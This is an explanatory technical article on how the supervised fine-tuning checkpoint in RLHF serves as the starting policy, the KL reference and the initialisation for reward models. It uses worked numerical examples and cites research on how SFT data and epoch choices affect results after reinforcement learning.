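# The supervised checkpoint in RLHF: starting policy, KL reference, and how its quality carries through to the final model

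## The three stages of RLHF and where the supervised checkpoint enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces a response by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. RLHF is one way to close that gap. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it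 within a wider family of preference fine-tuning methods, some of which learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

The classic pipeline has three stages. Developers train the pretrained model to imitate example responses, then train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. The supervised checkpoint is the model saved at the end of the first stage. Both later stages use it for several purposes, so its quality can affect the final model in more than one way.

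### One prompt through the three stages

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses Reddit posts and the short "TL;DR" summaries that people add to their own posts. In one example, a twenty-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, and he is nervous and would like tips. He and the girl, whom he met at a festival, will cycle half an hour to the beach. The post is the prompt, and a summary of fewer than 48 tokens is the response. We can use this post to illustrate each stage.

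The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It needs demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Here the response is the man's own summary of his post. Training changes the model's weights to raise the probability of each token of that summary, given the post and the tokens before it. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the response token at position t and π is the model's probability. Stiennon and colleagues kept a pool of 123,169 posts for this purpose. Their supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote a readable summary of the beach post, in which the man has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what they should bring and do. The summary leaves out that this is his first date and that he is nervous.

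Imitation has limits that more supervised training may not remove. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also encourages the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

In the second stage, labellers compare two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the best one. A labeller might see two summaries of the beach post and pick the one that mentions the man's nerves. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. The model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.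 Equal scores correspond to a predicted 50% chance that people will prefer either response, and a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that they will prefer the higher-scoring one.

In the third stage, the model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, in this case the choice of the next token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the original pipelines, runs in a loop. The policy generates a summary of the post, and the reward model scores the finished text. Another network, the value function or critic, estimates at each token what score the summary will receive. PPO uses the gap between estimate and outcome to make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and it limits the size of each update. The developers subtract a KL penalty from the score to discourage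 the policy from drifting from a frozen reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference model's, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

This stage doesn't need human-written summaries, so the team could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts. After PPO, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary of the beach post mentioned the first date, the cycling and the nerves, and asked for tips. The researchers chose this example because it was short, but it fits their wider result that labellers rated the PPO models above the supervised ones for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage of the post's content. At the larger model size, about a third of the PPO models' advantage over the supervised models came from writing longer summaries.

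### The checkpoint's roles

The supervised checkpoint can be used in five ways in this pipeline. It can generate the responses that labellers compare, provide the initialisation (starting weights) for the reward model and for the policy, serve as the reference model in a frozen copy, and act as the baseline in evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models in all five ways.

Sampling happens first, and labellers can judge only the sampled responses. If the checkpoint's summaries almost never mention a poster's state of mind, the comparisons will contain little information about whether a summary should mention it.

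Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of the Reddit experiment, follows the original in taking the body of the network from the trained SFT model and starting only the new layer from random weights. This choice is a convention, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a setup in which the reward model and value function start from a pretrained model and only the policy and reference come from an instruction-tuned one. The checkpoint can also set the zero point of the reward scale. In the recipe in *Efficient RLHF* (2023), developers often shift the scores so that the supervised model's responses average zero, which helps keep PPO stable.

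The policy's initialisation matters because PPO learns from responses that the policy generates. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their paper on NVIDIA's alignment software, *NeMo-Aligner*, treat SFT as a prerequisite, reasoning that a pretrained model is very unlikely to produce responses that follow instructions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports an experiment in which a policy that skipped SFT clearly failed in PPO training.

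The value function is tied less directly to the supervised checkpoint. Developers often initialize it from the reward model, since both networks predict scores. *Efficient RLHF* describes the four models that PPO needs in memory as two copies of the supervised model (the policy and the frozen reference) and two copies of the reward model (the frozen scorer and the value function). If the reward model was initialized from the supervised checkpoint, all four models derive from that checkpoint.

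This indirect inheritance looks like the least important of the links. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared value functions initialised from the reward model and from the SFT model, and the two runs converged to similar results. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) started a critic that reasons in text before giving an estimate directly from a pretrained model. Its final validation error was 0.056, compared with 0.051 for a critic that had its own supervised warm-up. Neither experiment tested a deliberately bad starting point, so they show that the usual initialisation can be replaced, but not how much harm a poor one could do.

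| Role | What the checkpoint contributes | What a weak checkpoint could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses for comparison | The candidates that labellers judge | The range of behaviour on which the reward model has evidence |
| Initialisation of the reward model | Weights that already encode the language and the task | The reward model's accuracy, above all when comparisons are few |
| Initialisation of the policy | The behaviour from which PPO starts exploring | PPO's chance of finding good responses to reinforce |
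| Frozen reference model | The distribution from which the KL penalty measures drift | The direction of the penalty, which would favour the checkpoint's own faults |
| Baseline in evaluation | The standard for measuring improvement | The measurement: a win over a weak baseline means less |
| Initialisation of the value function, by way of the reward model | First estimates of the score a response will earn | The early PPO updates, which rely on those estimates |

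The right-hand column lists possible harms. Some have experimental support and others are so far only plausible.

### How the arrangement formed, 2019 to 2022

A single model served as both the starting policy and the KL reference before the supervised stage was added to RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and called the initial language model ρ. They sampled four responses at a time from ρ and asked labellers to pick the best. They built the reward model from ρ with a random final layer. They also initialised the policy to ρ, penalised it for diverging from ρ and measured its improvement against ρ.

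Only some tasks used a fine-tuned ρ. For two style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books. This taught the model to continue books in general, without selecting for cheerful or vivid writing. Labellers preferred the policy trained with 5,000 comparisons to ρ in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For summarisation, ρ was the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

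The summarisation runs also include an early test of how a supervised start changes the result. The standard policy, trained with 60,000 labels, was what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. When they began the same procedure from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries, the rates fell to 6% and 30%. The starting model still had a large effect on the final one after two million episodes of PPO.

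It is less clear whether this effect of the supervised start was an improvement. Labellers preferred the copying policy to the one with the supervised start in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. The researchers also checked the accuracy of thirty summaries per dataset from each policy. They found 26 Reddit and 29 news summaries accurate from the copying policy, against 11 and 20 from the policy with the supervised start, which often paraphrased incorrectly. They suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would have inflated the copying policy's lead in the comparisons.

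A year later Stiennon and colleagues replaced ρ with a model fine-tuned on the task itself and took more care over the labelling. Their 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The team trained several supervised models in succession and collected comparisons throughout, and the labellers saw the faults of an earlier model more often than those of the model that PPO improved. Adding up the label counts in the paper's appendix shows that about 58% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model included a direct sample from one of the first two supervised models, and only about 5% included one from the final pair, which were the starting points for the PPO runs.

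Ouyang and colleagues extended the scheme from summaries to general instructions, using GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and a team of about 40 contractors. The training sets contained 12,725 prompts for SFT, 33,207 for the reward model and 31,144 for PPO. In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so the reward model trained on far more comparisons than prompts. Most of the ranked responses came from supervised models and some from PPO policies.

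The source of the prompts changed from stage to stage. Contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts but only 20% of the reward-model prompts, and all of the PPO prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API. Those customers were using an earlier InstructGPT model trained only with SFT, so an early supervised model had some influence on the prompts as well as the ranked answers.

Labellers rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt higher, the SFT model higher still and the PPO model highest. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model was the common baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models compared, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. In the actual runs, the PPO policy and its reference came from a separately trained SFT checkpoint and the reward model came from a third model, although the published diagram shows a single supervised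 model being used in the later stages.

A team split the roles in this way and still got a strong result, which suggests that the checkpoint's roles are separable and need not matter equally. It is also unclear how much of a final model's quality was present before PPO began. When Shen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the supervised checkpoint scored 7.96 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark on which another language model marks answers out of ten, and PPO raised the score to 8.13. Because the test left little room for improvement, a gain of that size could mean either that PPO added little or that the benchmark didn't measure what it added.

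*It Takes Two* (2024) used a more systematic design, running PPO on every pairing of ten policy models and ten reward models of increasing accuracy. All were made from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One policy model had no SFT, and the rest had between 50 and 10,000 SFT examples. This design can separate the policy's contribution from the reward model's, but not the effect of the starting policy from that of the KL reference, because the supervised model served as both. Experiments that change one of the checkpoint's roles while holding the others fixed are therefore needed to find which roles carry its weaknesses into the final model, and how large each effect is.

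## Why the starting policy and the reference are the same model

The starting policy and the reference model have different effects, even when one checkpoint fills both roles. The reference is part of the objective, so it helps determine which policy is best. The starting policy is not part of the objective, but it determines which responses PPO samples first, and so what a run of limited length is likely to find. The mathematics doesn't require the two to be the same model, but there are practical reasons to use one checkpoint for both.

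### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x and a response y, PPO maximises the average of this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the frozen reference. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so on average the second term is the KL penalty.

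The best possible policy has an exact formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, derives it in a few lines. For a given prompt, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Dividing each term by this sum gives a set of probabilities that add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

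Rearranging this gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). When we substitute that expression into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

average of R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π*.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses. The optimal policy's odds between them are the reference's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore doesn't change the optimum, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues kept the reward scale consistent by normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from ρ.

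The formula does not include the initialisation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities. If the reference gives every response some probability, there is exactly one best policy, π*, wherever training begins. However, PPO adjusts a network's weights and cannot set the probabilities directly. The network may be unable to represent π*, and training may stop well before reaching it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of this objective.

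Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO fell short of the optimal policy in a case where they knew the true reward. They used a 124-million-parameter model and a classifier that scored how positive a passage sounded. To estimate the optimal policy's reward, they drew many continuations from ρ and weighted each by exp(r/β). After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, the PPO policies earned clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. Runs of two million continuations therefore leave room for the starting policy to affect the result.

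### A worked example with three responses

To see how much the reference matters, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one good, one adequate and one poor, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A strong reference gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, while a weak one gives them 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80.

With the strong reference and β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e², e and 1. The results are 2.22, 1.63 and 0.10, which sum to 3.95. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03.

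| Reference | β | Good | Adequate | Poor | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 2.38 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0.91 |

With the weak reference and the same β, the good response reaches a probability of only 0.05, and the poor one is still the most likely. The reward function is perfect in this example and the optimisation is exact, so the whole difference comes from the reference. The KL is almost the same in the two cases, so one could not tell from the KL alone which reference was weak.

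Lowering β to about 0.3 raises the probability of the good response to 0.56 even with the weak reference, but this takes a KL of 2.38 nats, more than fourteen times the KL needed with the strong reference. In a real run, a lower β also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

If the reference gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward, because the optimum multiplies the reference's probability by a finite factor. As Zhao points out, neural language models usually give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Suppose the reference produces one kind of response once in a million attempts, and all its other responses earn the same reward as each other. With β = 1, the rare kind needs a reward lead of about 13.8 to make up half of the optimal policy's responses. Labellers would almost never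 prefer the alternative to a response with that lead, so comparisons could not measure the lead with any precision.

### What the KL term is for

Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both described the KL term as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the exact relation:

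−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the sum is higher when the policy gives more probability to responses that are likely under the reference. If the reference were uniform, the sum would be constant and the penalty would work as a plain entropy bonus. With a supervised checkpoint as the reference, the penalty encourages variety mainly among responses the checkpoint would produce.

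Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, emphasised that this would be true even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. They cited earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising a reward had made the output less fluent and less varied.

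The protection is weaker than it may sound. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the optimum cannot collapse because it gives every response a nonzero probability, but that probability can be negligible. With the strong reference and β = 0.1, the good response in the example gets more than 99.9% of the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the KL term can be used just to keep the policy close to the reference.

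Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that variety may not matter for a task such as summarisation, where one might care only about the single best output. But they argued that a full distribution also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that some methods of choosing an output use the whole distribution. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues sampled at temperature zero, which means always taking the most likely next token, so they did not use the policy's variety there. PPO still needed variety during training, because it learns from differences between sampled responses.

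The two OpenAI teams also wanted to keep the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model was valid, because a reward model's scores are less trustworthy on text unlike the responses it was trained on. This favours a reference whose outputs resemble the responses that labellers compared. In the runs where Ziegler and colleagues collected all their comparisons before PPO began, ρ had generated every compared response, so the match was close. The match was looser for Stiennon and colleagues, whose comparisons mostly involved earlier supervised models.

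KL may not be the best measure for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, cites a finding that the χ² divergence captures uncertainty better. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so χ² much more heavily penalizes responses that the reference would almost never produce. The reward model is also likely to have the least evidence about these responses.

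Ziegler and colleagues had another reason for their style tasks. Labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the team relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. The reference therefore partly defined a good answer, so any incoherence in ρ also became part of the target.

These reasons favor different references. A uniform distribution would be enough for entropy, the models that wrote the compared responses would be best for the reward model's validity, and the most fluent model available would be best for coherence. A supervised checkpoint is a reasonable compromise among the three, which helps explain why it became the default.

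### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues argued that KL-penalised training is a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each one by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to get a posterior. In the formula for π*, the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

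The appendix to their paper makes the comparison literal. If no reward is above zero, we can treat exp(r) as the probability that a response passes some test. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The same idea lets us sample from the optimum without reinforcement learning. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and gives passing probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. We could draw responses from the strong reference, keep each one with its passing probability and discard the rest. This takes an average of 1.9 draws per kept response, and 56% of the kept responses are good. With the weak reference and β = 0.3, the test is stricter and each kept response takes about 56 draws.

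This procedure has a reference but no starting policy. It illustrates what Korbak and colleagues considered the main advantage of their view, that it separates defining the desired distribution from approximating it. Either step can fail on its own. A poor reference or reward function makes the target wrong, while a poor starting policy or too little training leaves the policy far from the target, even if the target is good. When the same checkpoint is both reference and starting policy, a weak one can cause both failures, and it may be unclear from the final model which occurred.

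The Bayesian view also involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference, while the second divergence measures its distance from the optimal policy, π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later restatement of the argument, explains that maximising the penalised objective amounts to minimising the second divergence. In the strong-reference example, the policy starts 0 nats from the reference and 0.17 from π*, and ideal training ends with it 0.16 nats from the reference and 0 from π*. The KL from the reference is therefore expected to rise during successful training.

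*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a different Bayesian account, in which the reward model's parameters are unknown and the human feedback is the evidence. The prior in that account is over reward models, so it is not the reference model discussed here.

Korbak and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that maximising reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. One can accept their account of the reference without accepting this conclusion. They acknowledged that the account takes the reward model as given and offers little guidance on settings such as β.

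In published RLHF runs, the expected reward rose approximately in line with the square root of the KL from the reference, a pattern that the theory had not explained. The formula for π* does produce such a relation close to the reference, where the gain in reward is approximately the square root of 2 × V × KL, and V is the variance of the reward over the reference's responses. For the strong reference at β = 1, both this approximation and the exact calculation give a gain of 0.34. The approximation describes the ideal optimum near the reference, so it doesn't explain why real PPO runs should follow the pattern throughout training. It does show that the policy can gain little reward per nat of KL when the reference's responses all score about the same.

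### What the starting policy decides

PPO can reinforce a good response only after sampling one. The chance that eight samples include at least one good response is 94% (1 − 0.70⁸) if the starting policy is the strong model in the example, and 8% (1 − 0.99⁸) if it is the weak model. Neither probability depends on the reference or on β.

In the other 92% of batches, the weak policy can learn at most that adequate responses are better than poor ones. In about 17% of batches, all eight responses are poor, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. The odds are worse on real tasks. If a good response requires twenty separate correct choices, and the policy makes each one correctly half the time, it will produce a good response about once in a million attempts.

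Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this problem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training would make to the weights. For any prompt, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses shrinks, even when the average reward is far below the best possible. A prompt that nearly always gets equally bad answers therefore contributes almost nothing to training. The same is true under PPO.

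Experiments with the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base tested the prediction on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning had a limited effect on those prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not adequately fix the problem. Learning was still very slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration, so the problem is broader than failing to sample a good answer.

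Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning was the most promising remedy. SFT raises the probability of a demonstration whether or not the model would have sampled it, so its gradient need not vanish in the same situation. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. This is good evidence that the supervised stage is valuable partly because it makes later learning possible, although the models were small and the benchmark is much narrower than the work of a general assistant.

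A theoretical result suggests that better algorithms cannot entirely remove the difficulty. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of π*(y|x) to π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the reference to get a high reward by chance. In the three-response example, it is 1.9 for the strong reference at β = 1 and 56 for the weak reference at β = 0.3, the same as the numbers of draws in the sampling procedure above.

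Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm in their framework must generate at least on the order of this coefficient or exp(R_max/β) samples, whichever is smaller, where R_max is the largest possible reward. An algorithm that deliberately explores can do well with few reward labels even when coverage is poor, but it still needs the computation to generate that many samples. They classed PPO among the passive exploration methods, which find good responses only by chance and so need more labelled data too. Their proof covers a simplified family of policies. It also assumes that learning begins from the reference, so it doesn't show how much a better starting policy would help if the reference stayed weak.

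Early stopping makes the two roles harder to separate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with ending the run once the KL reaches a chosen threshold. It cites evidence that the penalty raises the reward-model score at a given KL but not the true reward. This is partly because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself, not from the frozen reference. A short run of small updates will therefore stay fairly close to its starting point even when β is zero. The starting policy then works as an informal reference, although the paper doubts that the Bayesian result formally applies in this case.

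### Why one model usually fills both roles

When the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) equals 1 for every response and its logarithm is 0. The penalty on the first batch is therefore zero, and the total reward R equals the reward model's score r. The gradient of the KL is also zero, because KL cannot be negative and the policy is already at that minimum. The first update therefore follows the reward alone. This requires the two models to match at the sampling temperature too, which Ziegler and colleagues ensured by building the temperature into the reference model, ρ, before training.

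The penalty remains small for a while afterwards because, near its minimum, the KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Starting from the strong reference, shifting one percentage point of probability from the poor response to the good one raises the average reward by 0.02 and the KL by 0.0007 nats. Shifting five points raises the reward by 0.10 and the KL by 0.019 nats, about 28 times as much. Early training can therefore improve the reward with little penalty, and the penalty becomes important only as the policy moves further from the reference.

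Using the same model for both also makes the KL easier to interpret. The KL starts at zero and then measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the policy and the reference differed at the start, the KL would also reflect that initial difference.

When the two models differ, the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference from the first update. Suppose the strong model in the example is the starting policy, the weak model is the reference, and β = 1. The penalised reward is then 2 − log(0.30/0.01) = −1.40 for the good response, −0.15 for the adequate one and 2.08 for the poor one. The penalty has reversed the order of the three rewards, and successful training would reduce the good response's share from 0.30 to 0.05.

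The table gives all four combinations at β = 1.

| Starting policy | Reference | KL at the first step (nats) | Chance of a good response in eight first samples | Good response's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0 | 94% | 0.56 |
| Strong | Weak | 1.50 | 94% | 0.05 |
| Weak | Strong | 1.41 | 8% | 0.56 |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | 8% | 0.05 |

The starting policy alone determines the sampling column, but it doesn't affect the optimum, which depends on the reference. A developer who improves only the starting policy may therefore see good early samples that later disappear, unless β is lower or the reference changes too, for example through periodic resets to a newer copy of the policy.

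Pairing a weak starting policy with a strong reference has the opposite problem. The target is good and the penalty helps pull the policy towards it, because the good response's penalised reward is 5.40 at the start and the poor one's is −2.08. But PPO can't act on that difference until the policy samples a good response, which it usually won't do in its first eight attempts.

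## Training and choosing the supervised checkpoint

The best SFT checkpoint depends on whether the model is the finished product or the starting policy for reinforcement learning. For a finished product, it is the checkpoint that gives the best answers now, but a checkpoint that scores lower at first can lead to a better final policy after reinforcement learning. The choice of demonstrations, the length of training and the use of pretraining data can each improve a checkpoint for one purpose and make it worse for the other.

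### InstructGPT's two recipes

Ouyang and colleagues trained different supervised models for the two aims. They trained the SFT baseline, which labellers compared with InstructGPT, for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, the usual sign of overfitting, but they kept training because the extra epochs improved reward-model scores and labellers' ratings. They selected the final checkpoint by its reward-model score.

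PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for only two epochs on a mix containing 10% pretraining data. The team also tried one epoch and pretraining shares of 0% and 50%, and found that PPO was not very sensitive to these choices. The PPO runs used a learned reward model and a KL penalty relative to the supervised model, so changing that model changed both the starting policy and the reference. The team did not try a supervised model trained for anywhere near the baseline's 16 epochs, so these results don't show how well PPO would work from a heavily overtrained start.

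A model's answers can improve while its held-out loss gets worse, because the loss is very large where the model is confident and wrong. The loss on each demonstrated token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Suppose that after one epoch the model's top choice matches the demonstration at 70% of positions. It gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.6 at those positions and 0.3 elsewhere, for an average loss of 0.72. After many more epochs, its top choice matches at 80% of positions. It now gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.99 at those positions but only 0.01 elsewhere, which raises the average loss to 0.93.

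A developer who plans to use the supervised model as the final product can reasonably accept this rise in loss. The rise matters more if reinforcement learning comes next, because an overconfident model rarely samples the alternatives that the algorithm compares.

### Which demonstrations to use

A good demonstration is one the model could have produced from the information it has. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent for the company T-Tech and had 2,760 replies from human operators to learn from. An automated checker compared 8,680 factual claims in those replies with the knowledge base and customer records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8%. The other claims may still have been true, since the operators could see records that the agent could not. But an agent that imitates such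 replies learns to state facts it cannot check.

The team then had a model rewrite the replies to keep only the supported claims, but the rewritten replies were still poor demonstrations. The agent trained on them addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent trained on filtered transcripts from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

The source of the demonstrations can matter even when they all cover the same subject. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of worked solutions. They sampled 16 answers to each test problem and measured average accuracy and pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16.

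| SFT data | Average accuracy (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| ScaleQuest-Math, 100,000 examples | 40.08 | 68.44 |
| NuminaMath-CoT, 100,000 examples | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| GSM8K, 7,400 grade-school examples | 9.50 | 37.32 |

A model from the same family wrote the ScaleQuest-Math solutions, so they probably resembled what Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have written. SFT on NuminaMath-CoT raised average accuracy slightly but lowered pass@16 by almost nine points, meaning there were more problems the model never solved in 16 attempts. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this decline.

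However, similarity to the model's own writing is not enough. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematical reasoning to see which supervised checkpoints gave the best results after reinforcement learning. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it does not need PPO's value function. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program checked the final answer. The KL coefficient was zero, so the experiments test the checkpoint only as an initialisation.

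SFT on the shortest worked solutions raised scores faster than SFT on randomly chosen ones, because the short solutions were closer to the models' own output and easier to learn. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on short solutions scored significantly lower. In one comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, every choice of SFT data substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning, but only the longest solutions and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones led to a better final model. The other choices made the final model worse. Demonstrations for a starting policy should therefore include difficult reasoning and a range of lengths, even if easier examples give a better score at first.

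### How many epochs

With too little supervised training, good responses can be so rare that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with an artificial task on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, the adding operation changes 48213 to 78213, and the moving operation then changes 78213 to 82137. Each problem required two to four operations, and a program rewarded only a fully correct sequence of steps.

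Qu first trained three small models on the two operations separately. They carried out single operations almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each. GRPO then brought no improvement in two of the three. When Qu gave one of these two, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked examples of combined operations before GRPO, it solved the problems in 6.4% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, the figures were 75.1% before GRPO and 98.8% after it. The examples helped because they showed the step that the model was missing.

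The third model, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 47.6% without any such examples. Qu found in the training logs that, before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. A model that scores zero on held-out problems can therefore still have rare successes on the prompts that reinforcement learning will use. The reward was verifiable, but Qu does not state whether the GRPO runs kept a KL term. The models and the task were also far simpler than those of ordinary RLHF.

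Too much supervised training is also a problem because it lowers the checkpoint's entropy. SFT treats the demonstrated token as the only right answer at each position, so extra epochs keep moving probability to it from every alternative. Suppose there are two sensible ways to continue a solution at some point. A checkpoint that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that point, and 16 samples will almost certainly include both. If more epochs on demonstrations that always continue the same way change the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy falls to 0.10 nats, and the chance that at least one of 16 samples takes the less likely route is only 28%. When only that route solves the problem, reinforcement learning will often miss it.

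Kang and colleagues saw results that fit this account. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's score after SFT kept improving with up to four epochs of SFT on the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two SFT epochs. In another comparison, eight epochs of SFT produced a better supervised model than two, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning.

With a fixed training budget, more passes through old examples leave room for fewer new ones. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored about 5% lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after SFT on diverse, unrepeated data than after SFT on repeated data. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse, unrepeated data scored 5.94% higher. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, models trained with more repetition, a higher learning rate or both led by 8.75% after SFT but trailed by 1.43%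 after reinforcement learning.

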